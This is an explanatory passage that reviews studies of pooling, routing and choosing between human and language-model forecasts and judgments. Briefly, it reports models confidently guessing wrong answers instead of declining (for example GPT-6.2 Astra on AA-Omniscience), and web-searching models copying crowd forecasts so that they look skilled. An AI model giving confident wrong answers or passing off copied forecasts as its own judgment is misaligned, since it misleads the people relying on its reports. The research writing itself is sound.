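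Tiwari and colleagues also sorted the market and crowd questions into four equal groups by how many people had taken part or how much they had traded. The models' combined weight fell from 0.202 in the group with the least participation to 0.149, 0.083 and then 0.029 in the group with the most. If the crowd gave an event a 60 percent chance and all four models gave it 80, the largest weight would move the forecast to about 64 percent and the smallest to about 60.6.

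Perhaps a large crowd has already picked up most of the information a model could add. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the source, how far ahead the forecast was and how confident the crowd was. But participation doesn't measure accuracy, and popular questions may differ from obscure ones in other ways.

This pattern suggests that a model would improve a lone manager's forecast more than a crowd's, but that extrapolates far beyond the study. Even the study's least popular questions had market or crowd forecasts, and they concerned public events, not one firm's projects.

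### What the weaker models can't show

Tiwari and colleagues held out 1,173 later questions, starting on February 26, 2026, for a final check. The gain was 0.0023, about the same as before, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so the pool may not have helped at all. They estimated that confirming a gain of this size would take about 1,800 separate events, and the check had only 947.

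The models also made all their forecasts after the fact. According to the stated cutoffs, their training data ended at least 31 days before the date of each question, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some information about the outcomes had leaked in. Any such leak would make the gain look larger than it was.

The study tested four models without search, so it can't show how much the strongest systems would add. A system that can search the latest news would have far more information about current events and should be more accurate, which would increase the gain from pooling. But the crowd has read much of the same news, so the system and the crowd may make more of the same mistakes, which would reduce the gain.

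### Stronger systems and market prices

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues pooled their system's forecasts with the crowd's in *Approaching human-level forecasting with language models*, giving the system a weight of 0.2. Tiwari's models later received about the same weight on the least popular questions.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a much stronger system. Several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently. Another model then looks up facts that might settle their disagreements and produces a single forecast. Finally, a formula moves that forecast away from 50 percent, because language models tend to be too cautious. Alur and colleagues also tried an earlier idea from Halawi and colleagues, in which a model reads all the forecasts and chooses a final figure. This did worse than a plain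 average because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

Alur and colleagues tested the system on 322 prediction-market questions about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each question (1,610 in all). The system's Brier score was 0.1258, about 14 percent worse than the market price's 0.1106, but combining the two was more accurate than using the market price alone. Tiwari and colleagues found the same pattern with weak models, but Alur and colleagues' markets had a fair amount of trading. Searching the news may have given the system useful information to add even in those markets.

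The gains from pooling are so small that a few leaked answers could produce them. The system searched for old news about events that had already happened, and such a search can return articles that were updated later. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 percent of the search results contained later information. They checked whether such leaks could explain the system's accuracy and concluded that its results were sound. But it would take fewer leaks to produce the pool's gain than to explain the system's overall accuracy. If leaks let the pool answer 3 percent of typical questions perfectly, its Brier score would improve by about 3 percent.

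Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, avoided this problem by saving search results while the questions were still open. They also repeated the searches after the outcomes were known, with filters meant to exclude anything new. For up to 92 percent of the questions, the repeated searches returned results that nearly revealed the answer.

In the saved results, every model tested was less accurate than the market, and two blends of model and market forecasts did slightly worse than the market alone. Only 144 questions had outcomes, so chance could easily explain a slight loss. The test also excluded questions on which the market was already confident, and market prices on the rest scored 0.215, not far from the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

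Better searching might still make such a blend worthwhile. Tao and colleagues examined the cases where models trailed the market by the most. Public information that the search had missed accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misread information did. Changing the search provider also affected scores more than changing the model did.

### When the model has read the crowd's forecast

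Paleka and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in evaluating language model forecasters* (2025) that a model that searches the web may find the crowd's forecast and repeat it. The copy will be as accurate as the crowd's forecast, so the model will look skilled in any test of accuracy. But the copy adds no information when pooled with the crowd's forecast, and counting it as independent support would be correlation neglect.

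Tiwari and colleagues measured the cost of this by showing their models the existing forecast before asking for their own:

| | Without seeing the forecast | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average disagreement | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Possible gain from pooling | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

The models became more accurate but about half as useful. Imitation is the obvious explanation, but the researchers note that the comparison doesn't prove it was the only cause.

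The same problem affects the claim of parity. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. *The Copier Line*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11, 2026. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. After allowing for the number of tests, none did better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A forecaster can therefore do well on these questions by submitting an accurate market price unchanged. If people and models both stay close to the same price, their similar scores are weak evidence about whether either could correct the other.

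A model that sees the market price doesn't always copy it. On a smaller set of 76 market questions from ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without the price. The system scored 0.085 without it and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096. The system combined the price with its own judgment and did better than either alone, though 76 questions are too few to establish how much better. An older system, the best overall in the original ForecastBench study, scored 0.109 on these questions, which was worse than the price included in its prompt.

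Researchers who want a model's forecasts to be independent have to hide human forecasts from it. Metaculus kept the professionals' predictions private until the contest was over, and Tao and colleagues removed search results that showed a question's own market price. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets from the system's searches. More simply, a manager can get the model's forecast before giving it anyone else's.

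### When one side is much stronger

Adding people to a strong model can make its forecasts worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* studied forecasts for 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. Language models, 346 managers and three trained investors read the same summaries and judged which projects would raise more. The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, while the human correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combining the best person's judgments with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67.

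A plain average of two rankings whose correlations with the outcome are 0.74 and 0.45 beats the better one only if the rankings' correlation with each other is below about 0.3. A correlation that low is unlikely when both judges have read the same page and do better than chance. Giving the human ranking less weight might have avoided the loss, but 30 projects would have been a small sample for estimating the right weight. The people also had no private evidence, which is the advantage a manager would most expect to have over a model.

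Equal weights can reduce accuracy in the same way when every forecaster is a bot. In the summer Metaculus contest, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

People may still be better than models at conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens, for example whether a project would finish on time if the firm hired a second engineer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that some forecasting researchers thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, though the researchers were still working on a proper measurement. Managers often face conditional questions because they have to choose between courses of action. A firm that learned how to weight human and model forecasts from ordinary questions would probably rely too much on the model for conditional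 ones.

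## Deciding who is right when the person and the model disagree

If the manager predicts that a project will finish late and the language model predicts that it won't, someone has to choose between them, because yes-or-no answers can't be averaged. In the running example, the manager is wrong about 30 percent of projects, the model is wrong about 20 percent, and the error correlation is 0.4. They therefore disagree on about 23 percent of projects. The model is right in 71 percent of these disagreements and the manager in the other 29 percent.

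Someone who always sided with whichever judge was right would be right about 87 percent of all projects, compared with 80 percent for the model alone. That is the most that choosing could achieve. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would give 75 percent, halfway between the manager and the model. To beat a policy of always following the model, the chooser has to pick the right side in more than 71 percent of the disagreements. In general, the share to beat is

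(e₁ − J) / (e₁ + e₂ − 2J)

where e₁ is the error rate of the worse judge, e₂ that of the better judge, and J the joint error rate. The top line is the share of questions that only the worse judge gets wrong, and the bottom line is the share on which exactly one of them is wrong.

| Model's error rate | Error correlation | Disagreements | Share the chooser must beat | Accuracy of a perfect chooser |
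|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 38% | 63% | 94% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 23% | 71% | 87% |
| 10% | 0 | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 23% | 93% | 92% |

The task quickly gets harder as the model improves. In the last row, the manager and the model still disagree about 230 projects in every 1,000, but the manager is right about only 15 of them.

The manager's overall accuracy is a poor guide to who is right in a dispute, because the model's disagreement is itself evidence that the manager has made a mistake. In the running example, the manager is right about 70 percent of all projects but in only 29 percent of disputes.

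### Counting overrides

A firm can check more easily whether its manager is beating the model by looking only at the disagreements in which the manager overrode it. Each override either gains the firm a right answer or loses it one, so the firm does better than the model alone if more than half of the overrides are right. This is the same condition as the 71 percent. Campagner and colleagues prove that when the AI is the more accurate judge, and nobody departs from an answer on which both agree, this condition is necessary and sufficient for complementarity.

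Their counts for the seven clinical studies show how often clinicians met it.

| Study | Disagreements in which clinicians kept their own answer | Share of these in which they were right | AI's accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 87% | 46% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 68% | 41% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 70% | 39% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 74% | 49% | 81% | 80% |
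| Endoscopy, colitis | 73% | 59% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 47% | 79% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 56% | 83% | 78% | 88% |

Campagner and colleagues describe the first four studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. The counts don't fit that description very well. In those studies, clinicians rejected the AI's answer in at least two thirds of the disagreements and were wrong more often than not when they did, so they seem to have overridden the AI too freely. The AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians in all four studies, so most disagreements were the clinicians' mistakes. Clinicians who habitually kept their own answers would therefore usually have been wrong in these cases, even if they were as vigilant as before. Testing whether reduced vigilance or this habit explains the results would require giving the same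 clinicians a weaker AI.

The X-ray study differed from the usual pattern because the orthopedists sometimes rejected an answer on which they and the AI had agreed. They did this 26 times and were wrong 16 times, a net loss of 6 right answers. When they had disagreed with the AI, overriding it gained a net 36 right answers, so they still finished well ahead of the AI.

### What confidence adds

A rule that uses only the two answers can rarely beat the better judge. In the running example, the model has a 71 percent chance of being right when the two disagree, so the rule should generally side with the model. The exception is when the manager is usually right in one type of disagreement. For example, the manager may hear of trouble early, and so usually be right when predicting a delay that the model doesn't expect. The firm could then follow the manager on those projects and the model on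 the rest.

Confidence gives whoever is choosing between the two answers more information. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to combine the answers of people and image-recognition programs that accounts for how each expresses confidence. In the study's data, people rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the programs gave a probability for each possible answer.

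*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to language models. Each judge has a score for each possible answer, and the right answer tends to score higher, by a wider margin for better judges. The method avoids correlation neglect by allowing the two judges' scores to be correlated, so that a question that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The person's scores are hidden, but they determine the person's answer and stated confidence. The researchers estimate all of this from questions with known answers. They can then calculate which answer to a new question best explains both judges' responses.

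Fitting this model would have taken 12 or 13 days on a desktop computer, so Yáñez and colleagues also devised a simpler rule that takes seconds. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, it calculates

log-odds of A = b + w₁ × (person's confidence) + w₂ × (model's confidence)

A judge's confidence counts as positive if they chose A and negative if they chose B. The weights come from past questions, and a judge gets a larger weight if they are more accurate or if their confidence is a better guide to their accuracy. The constant b adjusts for one answer being right more often than the other.

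Suppose b is 0, the manager's weight is 0.02 and the model's is 0.03. The manager is 80 percent confident that a project will be late, which adds 1.6. The model is 40 percent confident that it won't be, which subtracts 1.2. The total is 0.4, so the rule predicts a delay, with a probability of 60 percent. If the model's confidence had been 60 percent, the total would have been −0.2 and the rule would have predicted no delay.

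The researchers tested the rule on BrainBench, the test with real and altered neuroscience abstracts. They used 503 judgments by 171 neuroscientists on 100 questions, along with the answers of three Llama 2 models. People rated their confidence on a slider, while a model's confidence was calculated from how much more predictable the wording of its chosen version was to the model than that of the other version. To test the rule on each question, the researchers set its weights using the other 99.

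The models were more accurate than the neuroscientists, yet adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers made every judge equally confident on every question, the advantage of the teams with a person was no longer detectable (p = 0.36). That makes sense for a team of one person and one model, since the rule will then almost always follow whichever has the greater weight. Confidence mattered less on the distorted pictures from Steyvers and colleagues' study, where removing it made no difference to teams that included a person and slightly helped teams of machines alone.

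Yáñez and colleagues chose conditions that gave people a good chance to contribute. They passed over models that did better on BrainBench, and used questions written by GPT-4 because the gap between people and models was smaller on those. They acknowledge that a much stronger model would leave a person less to add. The teams in the statistical comparison shared the same people, models and questions, so the evidence for the main result is weaker than its p-value (below 0.0001) alone would indicate. On the other hand, each neuroscientist judged only three questions, too few to tell the good ones from the poor ones. A firm with a long record of one manager's forecasts could use it to decide how much weight to give that manager's judgment.

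### Is there a correlation above which confidence can't help?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have proved that once the correlation between two judges' errors reaches a critical value, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better judge. The paper puts the critical value at 0.8 for two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time.

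We can test this using their own assumptions. Each judge receives a signal that is normally distributed around one value if the project will be late and around another if it won't. Confidence depends directly on the signal. A judge's sensitivity, d, is the distance between the two values in standard deviations, and the judge is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge who is right 80 percent of the time has a sensitivity of about 1.68.

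If two judges are equally sensitive and the noise in their signals has correlation r, the best rule is to average the signals. Averaging leaves the distance between the two values unchanged but multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by √((1 + r)/2). The result is

combined sensitivity = d × √(2 / (1 + r))

This is greater than d whenever r is below 1, so the pair does better than either judge alone. Two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time reach 88 percent together if r is 0, 83 percent if r is 0.5, 81 percent if r is 0.8, and 80.1 percent if r is 0.98.

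The theorem's critical value of 0.8 applies to the correlation between the two judges' errors, which is lower than the correlation between their signals. But a signal correlation of 0.98 still produces an error correlation of about 0.86, which is above the critical value. The judges then disagree on about 4.5 percent of questions, and the best rule for choosing between them is right on about 53 percent of those. The gain is negligible, at one right answer in more than 800 questions, but under the theorem no gain should be possible.

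The figure of 0.8 also doesn't follow from the paper's formula. For two judges with the same accuracy, a, the formula reduces to a²/(1 − a). At 80 percent accuracy, that comes to 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula gives a critical value equal to a only when a is 50 percent, and Guo, Wu and Yiu say that the formula is exact only near chance. Even near chance, averaging the signals helps at any correlation below 1.

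They also checked the theorem against 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition programs. The average gain was 4.2 percent for pairs below the critical value and 0.3 percent for pairs above it, with a 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 0.8. The second result is consistent with either no gain or a very small one.

The claim is closer to the truth when one judge is better than the other. The gain then disappears when the correlation between their signals equals the worse judge's sensitivity divided by the better judge's. For the manager and the model, this ratio is about 0.62, and an error correlation of 0.4 between them implies a signal correlation of about 0.63. So if their evidence took this form, even the best possible use of both judges' confidence would leave the firm's accuracy at 80.0 percent, the same as the model alone, although a perfect chooser would reach 87 percent. The manager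 would be right in about a third of the cases the model gets wrong, but the manager's confidence would not help the firm identify those cases.

Above the critical correlation, the firm can again gain something from the manager's signal, but only by giving it a negative weight, as with Bates and Granger's forecasts.

Real evidence is often a single strong fact, such as the news that a key engineer is leaving, rather than a smooth, noisy signal, and the manager knows that they have it. Suppose the manager has such a fact in 40 of the 67 projects per 1,000 where only the manager is right. Overriding the model on those 40 alone would raise accuracy from 80 to 84 percent, provided that such facts rarely mislead. How much a firm can gain therefore depends on whether the manager can recognize the cases where they know better, and neither the coverage nor the correlation measures this.

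### Sending each question to one judge

Routing uses either the person's answer or the model's for each question, without blending them. For example, a firm might follow the model when the model's confidence is at least 70 percent and ask the manager otherwise. This threshold only makes sense if the model's confidence is calibrated, so the firm first has to compare the model's stated confidence with how often its past answers were right.

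*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports the most thorough test of routing with a language model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of expert knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts, and spotting deception. GPT-5 mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its choice. The researchers also recruited more than 420 people online. At least three of them answered each question, and the majority answer counted as theirs. The researchers set aside one test on which the model was right 98 percent of the time, which left 1,586 questions.

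They used 40 percent of these questions to calibrate the people's and the model's confidence and to choose thresholds for each kind of task, and kept the other 952 for the final test. One routing rule sent a question to people whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. A stricter rule also required the people's confidence to be high enough, and another required it to be higher than the model's.

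| | Accuracy on the 952 questions |
|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% |
| Model alone | 68.9% |
| Best routing rules | 69.3% |

On 8.9 percent of all questions, people were right and the model was wrong. A method that always picked the correct answer when either had it could therefore have reached about 78 percent accuracy. Routing gained 0.4 points, or roughly four questions out of 952, which is less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

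Overlapping errors only partly explain this. The figures imply an error correlation of only about 0.3, lower than in the running example, and people were right on nearly three in ten of the model's mistakes. But those mistakes were hard to identify, because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the deception tasks, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Those tasks included the two tests on which the errors of people and the model differed most usefully.

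Routing also helps only if people are more accurate than the model on the questions they are sent. Xu and colleagues found that, on 122 test questions where the model was among its least confident, it got 37.7 percent right and people got only 28.4 percent. These questions were mostly hard for people too, so sending them all to people would have lowered accuracy. The routing rules in the main test used the model's answer for about 93 to 99 percent of questions.

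The researchers also tried to improve people's answers on the low-confidence questions. One version showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's. But most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. They gained 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests people relied too heavily on the answers they saw.

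In another version, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure of to people. This helped with questions that divide into independent parts, such as looking up several facts. It badly hurt accuracy on graduate-level science questions, and it failed on questions about deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about the AI's behavior. Over all 952 questions, neither kind of help beat plain routing.

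The evidence that the gain was small is much stronger than the evidence that there was any gain. Xu and colleagues estimate that the study had only a 5.4 percent chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.4 points, barely above the 5 percent chance that a standard test finds a difference when none exists. The 69.3 percent is also the best result from several rules, so it slightly overstates how well routing works.

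The participants were members of the public, many of whom could not have answered questions written for experts. Experts might do better on the questions that were hard for the model. The participants also had no private evidence, unlike a manager who knows the project. Every result comes from one fairly small model, and some of the questions may have been in its training data, since they came from public tests.

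### Models that admit when they don't know

A model can do some of the routing itself by declining to answer when it doesn't know, but models differ widely in how often they do so. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports results for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models may decline to answer. At maximum effort, the model guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. By contrast, the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that fewer wrong guesses helped Google's Gemini 4 Argon match an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on its overall index.

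Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59 percent of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions. If the second guesses on only 4 percent of them, it gives one or two wrong answers and declines 38. Anyone using the first model has to find about 24 mistakes among 84 answers, while the second has already declined nearly all the questions that need a person.

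A model can have a low guessing rate without answering many questions correctly. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1 percent, which it could achieve by declining almost every question. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often, but it answers more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. A manager with good sources of their own might still prefer a model that declines more, because they can look up the questions it declines.

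These are questions of fact, for which a model either has the answer or doesn't. Nobody knows in advance whether a project will be late, so a model that declined every uncertain question would be useless as a forecaster. The manager needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the projects given a 70% chance of being late do turn out late, and the guessing rate doesn't measure calibration.

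### Asking a second person

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that doesn't use anyone's confidence. A person and a machine decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Every final decision therefore has the approval of at least one person.

If people are right with probability p, the machine is right with probability m, and all their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

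pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)mp

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person chooses the right answer. The average number of people needed is 1 plus the probability that the first person and the model disagree.

If managers are right 70 percent of the time and a model 80 percent, the tree is right 83 percent of the time and needs an average of 1.38 managers per decision. A majority vote of three managers, in which the third votes only to break a tie, is right 78 percent of the time and needs an average of 2.42.

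The advantage over the model depends on the errors being nearly independent. Berger and colleagues also give a version of the formula for correlated errors, in which the model and the second person each tend to follow the first person's answer. The table applies it to the running example, with an error correlation of 0.4 between the two managers as well as between the first manager and the model:

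| | Independent errors | Error correlations of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 70% | 70% |
| Majority vote of three managers | 78% | 73% |
| Confirmation tree | 83% | 76% |
| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

The second manager, like any other chooser, has to pick the right answer in more than 71 percent of the disagreements. A manager who is right 70 percent of the time, regardless of what the others think, would fall just short. One who tends to make the same mistakes as the first manager does much worse, because the first manager is wrong in most disagreements.

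Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing collections of human and machine judgments: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on fake videos, and one on whether defendants would be arrested again. The results follow the last column of the table. In all six, the tree beat a three-person majority vote by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points with 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions, but the machine alone beat the tree. In five, people agreed with each other more than with the machine, beyond what their accuracy would explain. Only one of the collections, from ForecastBench, used a language model.

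A firm that cares only about accuracy would have done better to follow the machine in all of these cases. The tree is more useful where the law or the firm's own rules require a person to approve each decision, or where two people already make it. For example, European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. With the tree, a second radiologist would be needed only when the first disagreed with the machine.

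The tree also lets a firm choose which mistakes to avoid without changing how its managers judge projects. The firm sets the probability of delay at which the model counts as predicting one. If the threshold is 20 percent, the model will predict many delays, and a project it flags will be classed as on time only if both managers say it will be. This suits a firm for which unexpected delays are very expensive. If the threshold is 80 percent, the model will seldom predict a delay, so most warnings will need the support of both managers.

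## What changes when the person sees the model's answer

Most people who use a language model read its answer before making up their minds, rather than writing down their own answer and letting a rule combine the two. The correlation between their errors and the model's then depends on how they treat the model's answer, as well as on the information each started with.

Suppose the manager in the running example starts reading the model's forecasts before making a forecast, and adopts the model's answer in a random half of the cases where the two would have disagreed. The manager's error rate falls from 30 to 25 percent, which is still higher than the model's rate of about 20 percent. The error correlation rises from 0.4 to about 0.67, and the manager's coverage of the model's errors falls from 33 to 17 percent, so the manager is now a worse check on the model.

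A manager who ignored the model would keep the correlation at 0.4 but learn nothing from the model's forecast. A manager might also treat that forecast as independent support for their own. This mistake, called correlation neglect, produced a forecast of 96 percent in the earlier log-odds example, when the evidence supported only 90 percent.

### Why the losses must come from the user

A perfectly rational person can't lose on average by seeing a model's answer, because they can always disregard it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses this fact to split the effect of seeing the answer into two parts:

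gain = value of the new information − cost of misusing it

The first part is the value of the information, which is what an ideal user would gain from the model's answer. This user knows how reliable each source is and how much the two overlap, and so gives the answer the right weight. The second part is the loss from misuse, which measures how far the real person's decisions are from the ideal user's. The equation is exact for squared error and some other common measures. The value of the information can't be negative, so if people do worse with a model than without it, the loss from misuse must be larger.

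This is a mathematical result, so no experiment could refute it. "Misuse" is used broadly here and includes a manager giving a new model too little weight because nobody has tested it yet, even if that caution was reasonable.

A model's answer can be much more or less useful to a person who has already made a judgment than it would be on its own. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only the doctor examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5 percent chance of having it. If the AI also flags it, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83 percent. The second flag could justify a treatment that would otherwise be too risky. If the AI had read the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, its flag would have added almost nothing.

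To calculate the cost of correlation neglect, the paper treats each judgment as the average of a number of equally good clues. If each clue has an error variance of 1, someone who takes the model's judgment as independent has an expected squared error of

(T + 2s) / T²

Here s is the number of clues both have used, and T is the total number of clues the person thinks they have, with the shared ones counted twice.

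Suppose a manager has four clues about how late a project will be, and the firm's past record is worth another four. The manager's expected squared error is 1/8, or 0.125. The model also has four clues, three of which the manager already has. A manager who ignores this overlap counts 12 clues and has an error of 18/144, which is also 0.125, because double counting cancels the entire benefit of the one new clue. An ideal user would have lowered the error by about 7 percent. If a more expert manager had nine clues, shared three of them with the model, and also ignored the overlap, seeing the model's estimate would raise the error by about 3 percent.

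Seeing the model's answer generally helps a person who already has fewer than half of the model's clues, even if they count the shared clues twice. If the person has more than half, seeing a weak model's answer does harm, but seeing a better model's answer may help. When the overlap is higher still, a person who ignores it should either work alone or leave the decision to the model, whichever is more accurate.

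The paper concludes that automation must eventually become the better choice if models keep improving and people don't get better at using them. But under its equations, this can happen only after the AI becomes better informed than the person. The AI may never become better informed if most of what matters about a project is never put anywhere the model can read it.

### A test with radiologists

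Radiologists made this mistake in the experiment behind *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability that each patient had certain conditions. They saw either the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's history, or all three. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. It had never seen the histories, which included lab results and vital signs, so they were the radiologists' private evidence.

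The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 different cases, 15 under each condition, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data. In the other two, radiologists read the same case both with and without the AI, which showed how each person's judgment changed. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

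The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved toward them, but their accuracy didn't improve on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the patient's history did improve their accuracy. The radiologists' estimates got better when the AI's predictions were very confident and worse when they were uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident.

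Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together explain this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated its predictions as independent of what they had already seen. The first mistake alone can't make anyone worse off, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still gains something, but the second can. Suppose a condition is rare and a radiologist has judged a faint shadow harmless. Based on the same shadow, an AI gives a 40 percent chance of disease. If the radiologist treats this as new evidence, they may raise their estimate when they should have left it nearly unchanged.

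Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist working without the AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, the hospital should send many more cases to radiologists working with the AI.

People may also change how they use an AI as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the cases the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12 percent. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, but mortality is a rough measure of how accurately radiologists read scans.

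### The results of 106 experiments

The 106 experiments that MIT Sloan describes come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of work published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
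|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better alone, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better alone, on decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better alone, on creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because the better of two noisy scores is often higher partly by chance.

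Two of the experiments show how much the benefit of seeing an AI's answer depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was 73 percent accurate. They were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by always using its answer. In the other, the same kind of participants classified pictures of birds with help from an equally accurate AI. They were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent with the AI.

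In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation may be that people tend to keep their own answers, which helps only if they are the better judge. But keeping their own answers couldn't have raised participants' accuracy on the bird pictures from 81 to 90 percent, so they probably recognized many of their mistakes when the AI disagreed.

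All these experiments predate the current models. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so the loss of 0.54 may be a better guide than the average. But the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias*. More recent results are also mixed. The combination did better in the inventory game, but the AI alone did better in four of the seven clinical studies.

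### Why a bad assistant can help

Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether even a poor assistant can help people forecast. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on the last day of the year. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that didn't give forecasts. Because every group had a model, the experiment doesn't show how any of them would have compared with unaided people.

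Compared with the control group, average error was 24 percent lower with the good assistant and 28 percent lower with the bad one. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Yet the bad assistant's own forecasts were further from the truth on all six questions.

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on these results. Many forecasts were far too low, perhaps because people confused computing power with Bitcoin's price, and the bad assistant led people to forecast much higher numbers. Without that question, the good assistant lowered the average error by 41 percent and the bad one by 29 percent. These figures call for some caution because the researchers decided to leave the question out after seeing the results, but the bad assistant helped whether or not the question was included.

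Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may lead people to think more carefully. But a poor forecast could also help directly, by giving a rough idea of the right range to someone who has none. Few people know whether the world has thousands or hundreds of thousands of flights a day. The results for each question give some support to this second explanation:

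| Question | Error in the bad assistant's own forecast | Change in participants' error, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 13% | −54% |
| Commercial flights | 46% | −92% |
| Bitcoin computing power | 57% | −26% |
| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | 70% | +16% |
| AI papers published | 322% | −31% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 471% | −4% |

The bad assistant helped most on the two questions where its own forecast was closest to the truth. This suggests that careful thinking may not explain the whole benefit, but six questions are too few to be sure. A better test would use a strong model that discusses the questions but gives no numbers.

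If people gain mainly by adopting the model's numbers, they will also adopt some of its errors, and they may gain less on questions they already know well. Schoenegger and colleagues found no sign that weaker forecasters benefited more than stronger ones, but measured skill with only a few short questions.

### When people know things the model doesn't

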